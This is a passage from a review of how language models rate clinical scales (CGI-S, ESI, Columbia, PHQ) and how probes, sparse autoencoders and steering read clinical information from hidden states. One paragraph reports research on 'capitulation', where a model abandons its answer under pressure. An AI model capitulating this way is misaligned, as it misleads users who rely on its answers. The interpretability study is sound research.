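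The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, graded all 516 posts and wrote the prompt. A high kappa in this study therefore means that a model's ratings agree closely with one expert's. Neither study included information about what later happened to the people who wrote the posts.

### Triage as information arrives

Models do better at triage when someone else has already gathered the facts. Srirag and colleagues gave six models 425 completed emergency department records. Weighted kappas between the models' ratings and the recorded ESI levels ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then tested models on conversations between a nurse and a patient, which language models had written from similar records, and revealed each conversation in five steps.

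After the full conversation, the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.46. For five of the six models, agreement with the correct level was lower than after the first four turns, although the drop was clear only for the two Qwen models. On 50 conversations written by emergency clinicians, the final kappas were higher, at 0.48 to 0.63, but giving the models more of the conversation still did not significantly improve agreement.

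The conversations contained enough information to choose the correct level. Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations and chose a level when they decided they had seen enough. Their kappas with the correct level were 0.89 to 0.94. Under the same rule, the models' kappas were 0.01 to 0.30. Most models chose a level a quarter or half of the way through the turns after the main complaint, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

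The models had difficulty using what they read. Claude and GPT could list warning signs from the later turns, and the signs that both identified averaged 3.8 per conversation for level 1 patients and 1.8 for level 5 patients. Yet in the four open models, whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of what it had been after the first four turns. This fits the earlier finding that the models' answers depended mainly on the patient's main complaint.

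The models' predictions clustered at levels 2 and 3. Every model rated level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, and many level 4 and 5 patients as more urgent. In a real department, these errors would delay care for the sickest patients and fill the urgent queue with people who could safely wait. Model B in the worked example had a similar pattern of errors, which its kappa of 0.86 did not show.

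The direction of error differs between scales. GPT-4o tended to overrate depression, the moderation tool overrated suicide risk, and the triage models rated cases at both ends of the scale too close to the middle. A correction that works for one instrument, such as lowering every score slightly, could therefore make scores on another less accurate.

### The limit set by clinicians' own disagreement

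No model can agree perfectly with clinicians who disagree with each other. Published reliability figures for the CGI-S are mostly about 0.7 to 0.8, and the kappas among the three psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins were 0.77 to 0.78.

A simple calculation shows how high a model could score against such raters. Assume that each psychiatrist's rating equals the patient's true level plus an independent error, and that two psychiatrists agree at r = 0.77. A model that always gave the true level would then agree with one psychiatrist at about

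2r / (1 + r) = 1.54 / 1.77 = 0.87

Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings cancels some of their errors. The reliability of the average is 3r / (1 + 2r) = 2.31 / 2.54 = 0.91. With 0.91 in place of r, the first formula gives a kappa of about 0.95 for the perfect model.

GPT-4o's agreement with the average rating was 0.85, which should be compared with the limit of 0.95 rather than with the psychiatrists' agreement with each other, 0.77. Its kappas with individual psychiatrists ranged from about 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and the prompt, against a limit of 0.87. On these notes, it performed about as well as another psychiatrist would, but could still improve. These limits hold only if the psychiatrists' errors are independent. If practising together gave them some of the same errors, their agreement with each other overstates how closely their ratings match the true level.

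| Scale | Material | Clinicians' agreement | Models' agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGI-S | 77 psychiatric notes | 0.77 to 0.78 between pairs | 0.70 and 0.85 |
| Columbia scale, 0 to 6 (Patil and colleagues) | 1,200 short posts | 0.82 between annotators | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Columbia-based, four levels (Krishnan and colleagues) | 516 posts | 0.94 to 0.96 between pairs, on 20 posts | 0.55 to 0.70 |
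| ESI | 50 simulated conversations | 0.89 to 0.94 with the correct level | 0.01 to 0.30 |

Patil and colleagues report higher figures for their models than for their annotators, but the two may not be comparable. The models' figures are weighted, while the annotators' 0.82 appears to be an ordinary kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, three psychiatrists agreed very closely on 20 posts, but the ratings for the other 496 rely on a single psychiatrist's judgement. Weber and colleagues did not consistently keep their raters' separate MADRS scores, so nobody can work out the limit that rater agreement sets for their model.

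Disagreement among clinicians matters most for the CGI-S, where it could explain much of the remaining gap between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists. It cannot explain the triage results, because the clinicians came close to the correct levels on conversations where the models did badly.

### Does the same patient get the same score again?

When a patient's score rises from 3 to 4 between visits, a psychiatrist needs to know whether the patient has changed. The rise means little if the model could have given a 4 at the first visit. Repeatability, which is whether a model gives the same score when it rates the same material again, is separate from accuracy, and most validation studies measure only accuracy.

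*Feasibility study on a noninvasive assessment of ALS patient emotional state* (Garbey, Lesport and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on transcripts of recorded clinic visits by people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Each model scored each patient's anxiety about breathing, mobility, nutrition and money from 0 to 3. The researchers submitted the same prompts again a few days later.

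Garbey and colleagues compared two sets of four scores by squaring the four differences, adding them up and taking the square root. The two runs typically differed by about 2 on this measure, which is equivalent to all four scores moving by one point or one score moving by two. The models' scores differed from the neurologist's by about the same amount. Garbey and colleagues also report that the largest change on a single question exceeded two points in 20% of Claude's outputs, 40% of ChatGPT's and 80% of Gemini's. Taken literally, a change of more than two points means the score moved from one end of the scale to the other.

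The sample was small. The comparison with the neurologist is also flawed, because the neurologist rated "concern" from 1 to 4 during a live conversation, while the models rated "anxiety" from 0 to 3 from a transcript. Their ratings could therefore differ even if both were right. The comparison between runs doesn't have this problem. Averaging several runs would reduce random variation, but it would not correct a model that consistently scored patients too high.

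A model's score can also change when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 patients, each with 15 clinically relevant features such as a diagnosis and a depression score, and asked four models to rate each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They then added up to 50 other details, five at a time, including eye colour, favourite sport and whether the patient likes chocolate. They used four versions of the prompt and repeated each condition five times, collecting 44,000 answers in total.

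The paper's abstract reports a significant effect across all models and prompts, but the detailed results are more mixed. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, the shift in scores grew significantly as details accumulated. This happened under all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, but under only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompting the model to act as a clinical expert gave the most stable scores overall, while requiring formal, causal logic tended to make them less stable.

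The largest jump came with the first five details, but ordinary variation between runs probably produced some of it. Panda and colleagues measured the absolute difference from the patient's original average score. An absolute difference can't be negative, so repeating the original prompt would usually produce a difference above zero. Some of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, may also be relevant to psychiatric risk.

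The reasons the models gave are harder to defend. In some answers, they subtracted 0.5 from the risk score for speaking two languages and added 0.5 for holding a driving licence, which they described as a possible "barrier to accessing care". These stated weights may not have produced the score. The basic prompt asked only for "a numerical risk score", and a scale with written levels might have constrained the models more.

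Changing the model can change a score much more. In *Hearing Health in Home Healthcare*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2025) had four models rate patients' overall health after 160 home visits, on a scale from 1 (good health) to 5 (a critical condition that calls for hospital referral). Their prompt described only the two ends of the scale. The table shows the average scores for the 57 patients who had no emergency visit or hospital stay in the first 60 days of home care.

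| Model | Vital signs only | Visit summary and vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.37 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.60 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.38 | 2.67 |
| MediPhi-Instruct | 5.00 | 3.25 |

Given only vital signs, two models rated these patients as nearly healthy and two rated them as critically ill or close to it. The visit summaries brought the average ratings closer together, but GPT-4.1 and MediPhi-Instruct still differed by a full point. Repeatability alone also doesn't make ratings useful. With only vital signs, MediPhi-Instruct rated every patient 5, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't help a nurse distinguish one patient from another.

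Chen and colleagues did not collect clinicians' ratings, so they compared the scores with what happened to the patients. With both kinds of input, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 3.14 to patients who went to hospital or an emergency department and 2.27 to the rest. Some of the recordings came from visits after the patient had returned home and may have mentioned the hospital or emergency visit, which weakens the evidence that the scores can predict these events.

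### One label, several readings

Written definitions reduce these differences but don't remove them. One post in the study by Patil and colleagues came from a person who described a suicide attempt the year before and asked about methods. Claude, GPT and Mistral rated it 6, LLaMA 5 and Gemini 4. Gemini mentioned the attempt in its answer, but wrote "No current prep" beside the question about suicidal acts. The official screening form asks about such acts over the person's lifetime and again for the past three months, while the prompt gave no period. The scores may differ because the models applied the question to different periods.

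Researchers also change what a scale's levels mean. Thinking about a method counts as a suicidal thought on the Columbia scale, but Krishnan and colleagues classify it as "behaviour". Their definition may suit a service that has to decide how quickly to respond, but a clinician who knows the original scale could take the label to mean that the person has already acted.

Models can also interpret a scale the same way as each other but differently from clinicians. In the CGI-S study, Llama-4 had a kappa of 0.79 with GPT-4o but only 0.50 to 0.68 with each psychiatrist. The six triage models agreed with one another more than with the correct triage levels, and taking their majority vote did not solve the problem. Agreement between two models on a patient's score is therefore weak evidence that a clinician would give the same score.

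A hospital can look for such differences by asking its own staff to rate a sample of cases without seeing the model's scores, then comparing the two sets of ratings level by level. For the ESI, the most important number is how many of the patients the nurses placed at level 1 were given a less urgent level by the model.

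## How is a clinical quantity read from hidden representations?

All the ratings compared so far were answers that a model printed. A probe instead estimates the rating from the model's internal numbers, so researchers have to build and test it separately.

### Building a probe

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, built a probe to estimate which patients with cancer would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. They started with 14,164 records, each containing a discharge summary and a label for whether the patient died in that period. They set aside 40% for testing and, because some patients had records under two cancers, removed every test patient from the training data. That left 8,126 training records, including 1,303 deaths.

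Next they ran Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on each summary and saved its hidden representations at the decision token. Other researchers average the representations of all the tokens in a text. The decision token's representation reflects the question in the prompt, whereas the average describes the text more generally. Both methods require the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model usually withhold, so outsiders can't probe it. The clinical studies in this section all used models that anyone can download.

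Zhan and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a hidden representation into a probability:

p = σ(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + b)

The h's are the numbers in the hidden representation, the a's are the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that Tang and colleagues used in their output layer. Fitting means choosing the weights and the constant that minimise

prediction error on the training texts + (λ / 2) × (a₁² + a₂² + …)

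The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because hidden representations are long. In the study by Basu and colleagues, each contained about nine times as many numbers as there were vignettes. When a representation has more numbers than there are training texts, some set of weights will almost always fit every training label perfectly, even if the labels are random.

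Researchers can use ridge regression to predict a score on a scale such as the CGI-S. It has the same kind of penalty but predicts the score directly as a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + b, and it measures error as the squared difference from the clinician's rating. A ridge probe could have produced the 3.8 in the opening example. Its estimates can fall outside the CGI-S range of 1 to 7, and it treats every step on the scale as the same size.

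Researchers also have to choose a layer. Zhan and colleagues tried six layers and three penalty strengths. They split the training data into five parts, fitted the probe on four and scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every part. The final layer with the strongest penalty did best. They ran the probe on the test records only after making this choice, and its AUROC averaged 0.868 across 11 cancers. Choosing the layer on the test records would have inflated that figure.

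### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's hidden representations contain only two numbers, and a psychiatrist has labelled four notes as severe or mild.

| Note | Hidden representation | Psychiatrist's label | Difference-in-means score | Logistic probe's probability of "severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | Severe | 15 | 0.65 |
| B | (6, 1) | Severe | 19 | 0.75 |
| C | (1, 2) | Mild | 5 | 0.25 |
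| D | (3, 0) | Mild | 9 | 0.35 |
| New note | (5, 1) | None | 16 | 0.65 |

The simplest probe uses the difference in means:

v = average of the severe notes − average of the mild notes

The severe notes average (5, 2) and the mild notes (2, 1), so v = (3, 1). A note's score is 3 times its first number plus 1 times its second. The severe notes average 17 on this score and the mild notes 7, so the natural cut-off is halfway between them, at 12. The new note scores 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16, so the probe labels it severe.

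A logistic regression with penalty λ = 3.15 gives weights of 0.50 and 0.25 and a constant of −2.125. For the new note, 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 − 2.125 = 0.625, and σ(0.625) = 0.65, or 65%. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because a straight line separates the four notes perfectly and larger weights would always bring the training probabilities closer to 0 and 1. The 65% therefore depends partly on the penalty the researcher chose.

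### Where the clinical scale enters

A model's own answer comes from a very similar calculation. Zhan and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to answer NEGATIVE if the patient was likely to die within 90 days and POSITIVE otherwise. The model gets its raw score for each word by multiplying the final hidden representation by a fixed set of weights for that word. Subtracting one set from the other gives

log [P(NEGATIVE) / P(POSITIVE)] ≈ u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + …

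The probe and the printed answer are both weighted sums of the same numbers. The answer's weights, the u's, come from the model's general training on text, whereas Zhan and colleagues fitted the probe's weights, the a's, to recorded deaths. The fitted weights raised the average AUROC only from 0.858 to 0.868, so the model's answer ranked patients almost as well as a linear probe could.

Most probes learn from clinicians' ratings rather than from deaths, so they depend on a clinical scale, as a stated score does. The scale for a stated score is in the prompt, where it can influence what the model computes, while the scale for a probe is in the training labels, and the researcher applies it after the model has processed the text. The probe also learns the raters' habits, as a fine-tuned model does.

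### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the quantity that researchers have labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels and rewrites each hidden representation h as a longer list of features, c, from which it then reconstructs the original:

c = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂c + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the weights in W₁ and W₂. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual training target, which is to minimise

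(squared difference between h and ĥ) + α × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero, so each text activates only a few. Researchers need a separate autoencoder for every layer they study, and training one typically costs $1,000 to $4,000 in rented computing.

The features are numbered columns. To name one, a person or another language model reads texts that activate it strongly and describes what they have in common. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, did this for MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They expanded each hidden representation of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features and showed GPT-4o up to 50 examples per feature, half of which activated it. GPT-4o proposed a name, and they then tested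 whether a language model given only that name could predict which new examples would activate the feature.

Most names failed this test. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) fell below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Some of the best names had a clear clinical meaning, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube (F1 0.96). Another described the use of the word "however" in the findings (0.93), so a reliable name doesn't always refer to a medical concept. Some features may have been harder to name because GPT-4o was given only text, while MAIRA-2 also reads images.

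### Checks on a probe

A high AUROC on held-out texts shows that a probe has found a pattern that predicts the label. Before researchers call this pattern the model's knowledge of a patient's condition, they need to rule out simpler explanations.

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels among the training texts and fit the probe again. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. With shuffled labels the average AUROC was 0.488, about chance, so their procedure did not produce high scores when the labels were unrelated to the texts.

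A shuffled-label test can miss a probe that memorises its inputs. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech. Their control task assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as real-task accuracy minus control accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the probed model.

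A probe might predict severity from which hospital ward wrote a note. Researchers could test for this by giving each ward a random label and training a probe to predict the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for the position of a step in a model's written reasoning. Its probes still separated successful from failed steps when they could not use position.

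The probe should also beat a classifier that uses only the words. Zhan and colleagues trained such classifiers on word counts, and their probe's AUROC was 0.025 higher. Even this small lead may overstate the probe's advantage, because the probe learned from 8,126 records covering all 11 cancers, while each word-count classifier learned from 264 to 1,733 records of a single cancer. Tayebi Arasteh's probe relied largely on wording, so this baseline would have been hard for it to beat.

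### Moving a probe to new text

A probe may pass all these checks and still fail on notes from another source. Mishra and colleagues tested separately several kinds of change that earlier tests had combined. They paired each of 500 US medical licensing questions from MedQA with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual online writing. The researchers trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC on new questions in the textbook style was 0.775.

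| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam source: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam source: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

The probes worked well on unfamiliar specialties. In all four models, clinical shorthand caused the largest drop of any writing style, which is a concern because hospital notes are often written that way. Training on a mixture of styles recovered an average of 0.06 on the three non-textbook styles. The size of the style drop is somewhat uncertain because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops of 0.08 to 0.16.

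On MedMCQA, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, close to guessing. When the researchers rewrote 100 of these questions in the MedQA format, the AUROC barely changed (0.561 before and 0.559 after), so the format did not cause the drop. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers are written. Because the differences between two exams in the same subject were enough to make the probes fail, a hospital would have to retest a probe on its own notes before relying on it.

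The probes' probabilities were also poor, differing from the actual share of correct answers by 0.34 on average. A standard correction reduced the gap to 0.14. For the two larger models, the probes worked about as well as asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading its probability of "Yes".

### Changing the hidden representation

None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, researchers change the hidden representation along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) applies this test to capitulation, in which a model abandons its answer under pressure. Removing one direction from the model had no effect, although it predicted capitulation with a score of 0.632, clearly better than shuffled labels. Removing another that scored 0.710 also had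 no effect, but removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

The fitting method also affects whether a probe finds directions that influence the model. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), regressions without a penalty put most of their weight on directions that had almost no effect on the model, whereas ridge regression favoured directions that did affect it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that difference-in-means directions classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression but had more influence on the model's output. Two probes with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in how well they show what the model is doing.

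### Depression symptoms in Gemma 3

*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) took its labels directly from clinical scales. The researchers split six depression instruments, including the MADRS and the PHQ-9, into 51 short excerpts. Two psychiatrists sorted these into 19 about mood and thinking, 24 about bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and 8 about suicidality. In a pilot, one instrument stood apart from the others only because it used bullet points, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every excerpt as plain third-person prose.

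They ran the excerpts through Gemma-3-27B and averaged the hidden representations over each excerpt's tokens. The three groups were furthest apart at layer 21 on three of the eight distance measures they tried, including the one that showed the largest separation. The average representation of each group at that layer became its "symptom vector". To score a new passage, the researchers found the mixture of the three vectors closest to the passage's own average:

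passage ≈ β₁ × mood vector + β₂ × bodily vector + β₃ × suicidality vector

The test used 423 passages from a memoir, a depression handbook and Reddit posts, with 141 for each kind of symptom. The table gives the median scores.

| What the passage describes | Mood score | Bodily score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Bodily symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

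Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the matching passages have the highest median in every column. But a clinician would usually read across a row to see which symptom stands out for one patient, and every row has its highest score under suicidality. A typical passage about low mood scores −0.08 for mood and 0.85 for suicidality. The scores can therefore rank passages on one symptom, but they can't yet serve as a patient's symptom profile. One likely reason is that each vector is a plain average rather than a difference between averages, so all three contain whatever is common to any text. This makes the vectors nearly parallel and the scores very sensitive to small changes.

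The researchers also built a single depression vector by subtracting the average for nine cheerful or hopeful excerpts, from sources including Tolstoy and the US Constitution. It separated the 423 depressive passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUROC of 0.789, but they say it is not reliable enough to classify individual passages. They did not report a word-count baseline, which might also do well because the two sets are such different kinds of writing. The rewriting also removed severity ratings from the excerpts, so these vectors distinguish kinds of symptoms and were not built to measure their severity.

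### Depression scores from people's own words

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Internal narratives parameterise affective states*, tried to predict severity. They ran two online studies with 1,257 participants in total. In the first, 704 people wrote answers to eight open questions about their mood, sleep, energy and other symptoms, then filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8.

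The researchers first had Gemma 2 9B read each written answer and choose the matching level on the questionnaire. Its choices correlated with the participants' own at 0.56 to 0.78, depending on the symptom. It tended to score people who reported no symptom too high and those with severe symptoms too low.

They then trained a supervised sparse autoencoder on the model's hidden representations. Like other sparse autoencoders, it is trained to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, but it is also trained to predict each questionnaire item and the total score. The scale therefore shapes the features from the start, and nobody has to name them afterwards. The researchers used 70% of participants for training, 15% for choosing the settings and 15%, only about 106 people, for testing.

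The autoencoder came close to the model's own answers for some symptoms but offered no clear gain in accuracy overall. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the autoencoder received an average over all eight written answers, while the model chose each level after reading the answer about that symptom. When the researchers shifted the hidden representations towards higher or lower severity, most of the model's questionnaire answers moved in the intended direction, which is better evidence of a link to the output than correlation alone.

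In the second study, 553 people listened to cheerful or gloomy diary entries and wrote a continuation. The autoencoder gave the gloomy continuations higher scores for feeling down, and people whose mood fell more tended to score higher. This shows that the autoencoder works on a new kind of writing. But the study varied only mood, so it can't show whether the "feeling down" score responds to low mood in particular or to any distress. As with the PHQ-8 models described earlier, the training labels were self-reports, not psychiatrists' ratings.

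### Disease categories in hospital notes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used labels that hospitals already produce. After a hospital stay, a trained coder assigns diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases. The researchers took the main code for each of 8,617 discharge summaries and grouped the codes into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or musculoskeletal disease. They then searched 11 models for features that responded to each chapter.

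The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen family and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma family, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for a full logistic probe in ten of the models. In the better cases, one feature did nearly as well as a probe with thousands of weights. These features responded to more than disease names, since only two or three of the ten best features for a chapter were active when the model read a bare diagnosis. Almost none were active on text about sport or food. On questions written by patients, the directions built from these features kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over guessing. In the weakest case, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.63.

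To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers asked each model to choose a note's chapter and added the correct chapter's direction to its hidden representation. In the five Qwen-family models, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points, well above the effect of random directions. In the Gemma family, the increase was at most 2 points, and for two models the result was compatible with no effect. So the evidence that models use these directions is much stronger for Qwen than for Gemma.

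However, the printed prompt gives the wrong code range for 11 of the 17 chapters. For example, it lists circulatory disease as 460–519, which is the range for respiratory disease. These errors may have impaired the models' performance. If the researchers also used those ranges to sort the notes, some of the directions have the wrong names.

Finally, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether activity along a direction could predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 41 musculoskeletal questions, once with no assigned role, once as a matching specialist and once as a specialist in another field. Before collecting ratings, the researchers predicted that clinicians would prefer whichever answer had more strongly activated the musculoskeletal direction. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers in pairs without knowing which role had produced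 them. The researchers later dropped three questions that asked for literature the model couldn't look up, leaving 228 judgements.

Excluding ties, the prediction was right 55.7% of the time, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.13). Accuracy was 66% in the half of pairs with the larger activation gaps and 76% (38 of 50) in the quarter with the largest. This pattern is encouraging, but the planned analysis did not include a split by gap size. The reported p-values are also probably too small, because the judgements are not independent: both raters saw the same pairs, and each case supplied three pairs.

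The measure tracks how strongly an answer engages with musculoskeletal disease, not whether it is right. In one case about repairing a collapsed shinbone surface at the knee, the student found the matching specialist's answer most useful, but the resident chose the answer given without a role, citing technical flaws in the surgical procedure.

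## Do hidden representations hold clinical information that the answer leaves out?

A probe sometimes predicts a clinical label much better than the model's own answer does. Researchers often take this to mean that the model has information it leaves out of its answer, and Basu and colleagues call the difference a "knowledge-action gap". If they are right, a clinician who reads only the answers misses information that a hospital could recover. But a probe has the advantage of training on hundreds or thousands of labelled cases, and it can use wording that correlates with the label for reasons unrelated to medicine. A large gap may therefore be due more to the labels, or to how the researchers scored the answers, than to the model.

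### Grading the evidence behind medical claims

Tayebi Arasteh gathered 20,611 medical claims, each graded high, moderate, low or very low for the strength of the evidence behind it, and tested 22 openly available models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, Tayebi Arasteh trained a logistic probe on 14,425 claims and used it to grade 3,093 new ones. Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to state grades for the new claims, first without examples and then after eight graded examples. The table gives the medians across models.

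| | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the reference grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The probes' median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718. Without examples, six models gave no usable grades, so the figures for stated grades exclude them.

Neither exact-match figure is good, although they differ by 25 points. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 have the grade "low", so always answering "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. Only three of the 22 probes scored above that. The rank correlations are better evidence, because a constant answer can't put claims in order. They show that the probes picked up some information about the grades and that the stated grades contained almost none.

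That information was mostly in the words of the claims. A classifier that used only counts of words and short strings of letters reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe on any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden representations to this classifier lowered its AUROC by 0.056 on average and did not improve it for any model. The smallest model gave the best probe (0.757, against 0.704 for a model in the same family with 14 billion parameters). If the probes were measuring medical knowledge, the larger model's probe should have done better.

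The probes also failed when the grading system changed. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on claims graded under two of the three systems and tested them on claims graded under the third. The mean AUROC was 0.520, about the same as guessing. On medical topics not used in training, the median AUROC was 0.58, with a range from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. The highest values came from topics whose claims all had one source, so those probes were probably detecting the source.

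The labels explain part of the gap. About 96% of the grades (19,870) come from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically processes reports of clinical trials. Its software estimates how likely each trial is to have a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the top quarter of these trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A typical claim from this source states a trial's findings in 22 words, for example that polished surfaces were slightly rougher than glazed ones. An expert who saw only that sentence would struggle to guess that its grade is "very low". The probe could learn how the software rates trials from thousands of examples, while the models had at most eight.

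Of the 513 claims graded "high", 395 have a different problem. They concern medical practices that a later trial overturned, and the grade describes the evidence before that trial. But the one example printed in full, about locked boxes for storing pesticides in Sri Lanka, reports the trial that found no benefit and calls the result a reversal. If a model's answer doesn't call this strong evidence for the boxes, the answer isn't leaving anything out. These texts are also unusually long, with a median of 130 words, so a probe can easily pick them out.

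Tayebi Arasteh accepts that the signal comes largely from wording but argues that the gap still matters, because a reader who trusts the stated grades will be misled. The results support that warning, but they give little reason to examine the model's hidden representations, since a simple text classifier performed better on the same task.

### Hazards in patient messages

Basu and colleagues' study has a more direct clinical use. Half of its 400 cases were vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, and the other half were real messages from a health programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians decided which cases contained a hazard that required action. The researchers then asked Qwen 2.5 7B to assess each case in its own words, because the format of an answer can affect triage accuracy.

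The reported gap of 53 percentage points mixes two kinds of measure. The model's answers caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, while the probe reached an AUROC of 0.982. The gap is still large when both are compared on the same measure, using the published counts. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the share of harmless cases left unflagged. The model's specificity was 84%, so its AUROC was (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.65. The answers' accuracy was 70% and the probe's was 96%.

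Some of the gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Their software counted a hazard as caught only if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". But the prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so the model often wrote to the coordinator, with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The software counted these replies as misses. A better version of the software raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, because the model had in fact caught 40 of the 79 hazards first counted as missed.

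Even the better version may undercount. The hazards include 21 cases about privacy and 16 about patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and a sensible reply to a privacy problem doesn't have to mention a doctor or an emergency.

The probe's figure has a weakness too, because the two collections contain very different shares of hazards.

| | Hazards | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
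| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A program that labeled every written vignette a hazard and every real message harmless would catch 132 of the 144 hazards (0.917) and correctly pass 188 of the 256 harmless cases (0.734). It would use no medical information, yet its AUROC would be (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 = 0.83, and it would be right in 80% of cases, compared with 70% for the model's answers.

Vignettes and real messages probably differ in style, so a probe could learn to separate them by style. The AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, before the model had done most of its computation, which suggests that surface features matter. The probe used an average over all the tokens in the case, and at that layer the average mainly reflects which words the case contains. Basu and colleagues don't report a classifier based on words alone, so readers can't tell how much the later layers add beyond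 what such a classifier would achieve.

Still, the source of the cases can't explain the whole result. AUROC compares every hazard with every harmless case, which makes 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs. In 11,232 of them, or 30%, both cases come from the same collection, so recognising the source can't help rank them. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 1.8% of all pairs wrongly. Even if all these errors fell among the same-collection pairs, the probe would still have ranked about 94% of those pairs correctly.

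That reassurance applies mainly to the vignettes. Only 2,256 of the pairs consist of two real messages, so the probe could have had an AUROC as low as 0.71 on real messages without changing the overall figure. The 12 real hazards are also too few for a precise estimate.

### Trying to correct the answers

If the model already holds the right information, researchers might be able to make it use that information. The usual method is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers *v* to a hidden representation *h* while the model writes its answer:

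new h = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the push. Basu and colleagues tried two versions of this method on Qwen. In both, *v* was the average representation of the hazards the model caught minus the average for those it missed, scaled to a standard length. They applied one version, which they call activation patching, at layer 22, and the other, which uses a "truthfulness separator vector", at layer 23.

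They also tried changing named parts of a model. Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model, calculates 33,732 named medical scores on the way to its answer, and researchers can overwrite any of them. For Qwen, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level across the hazards the model had caught.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards broken |
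|---|---|---|
| Steerling: set hazard-related scores to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set random scores to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
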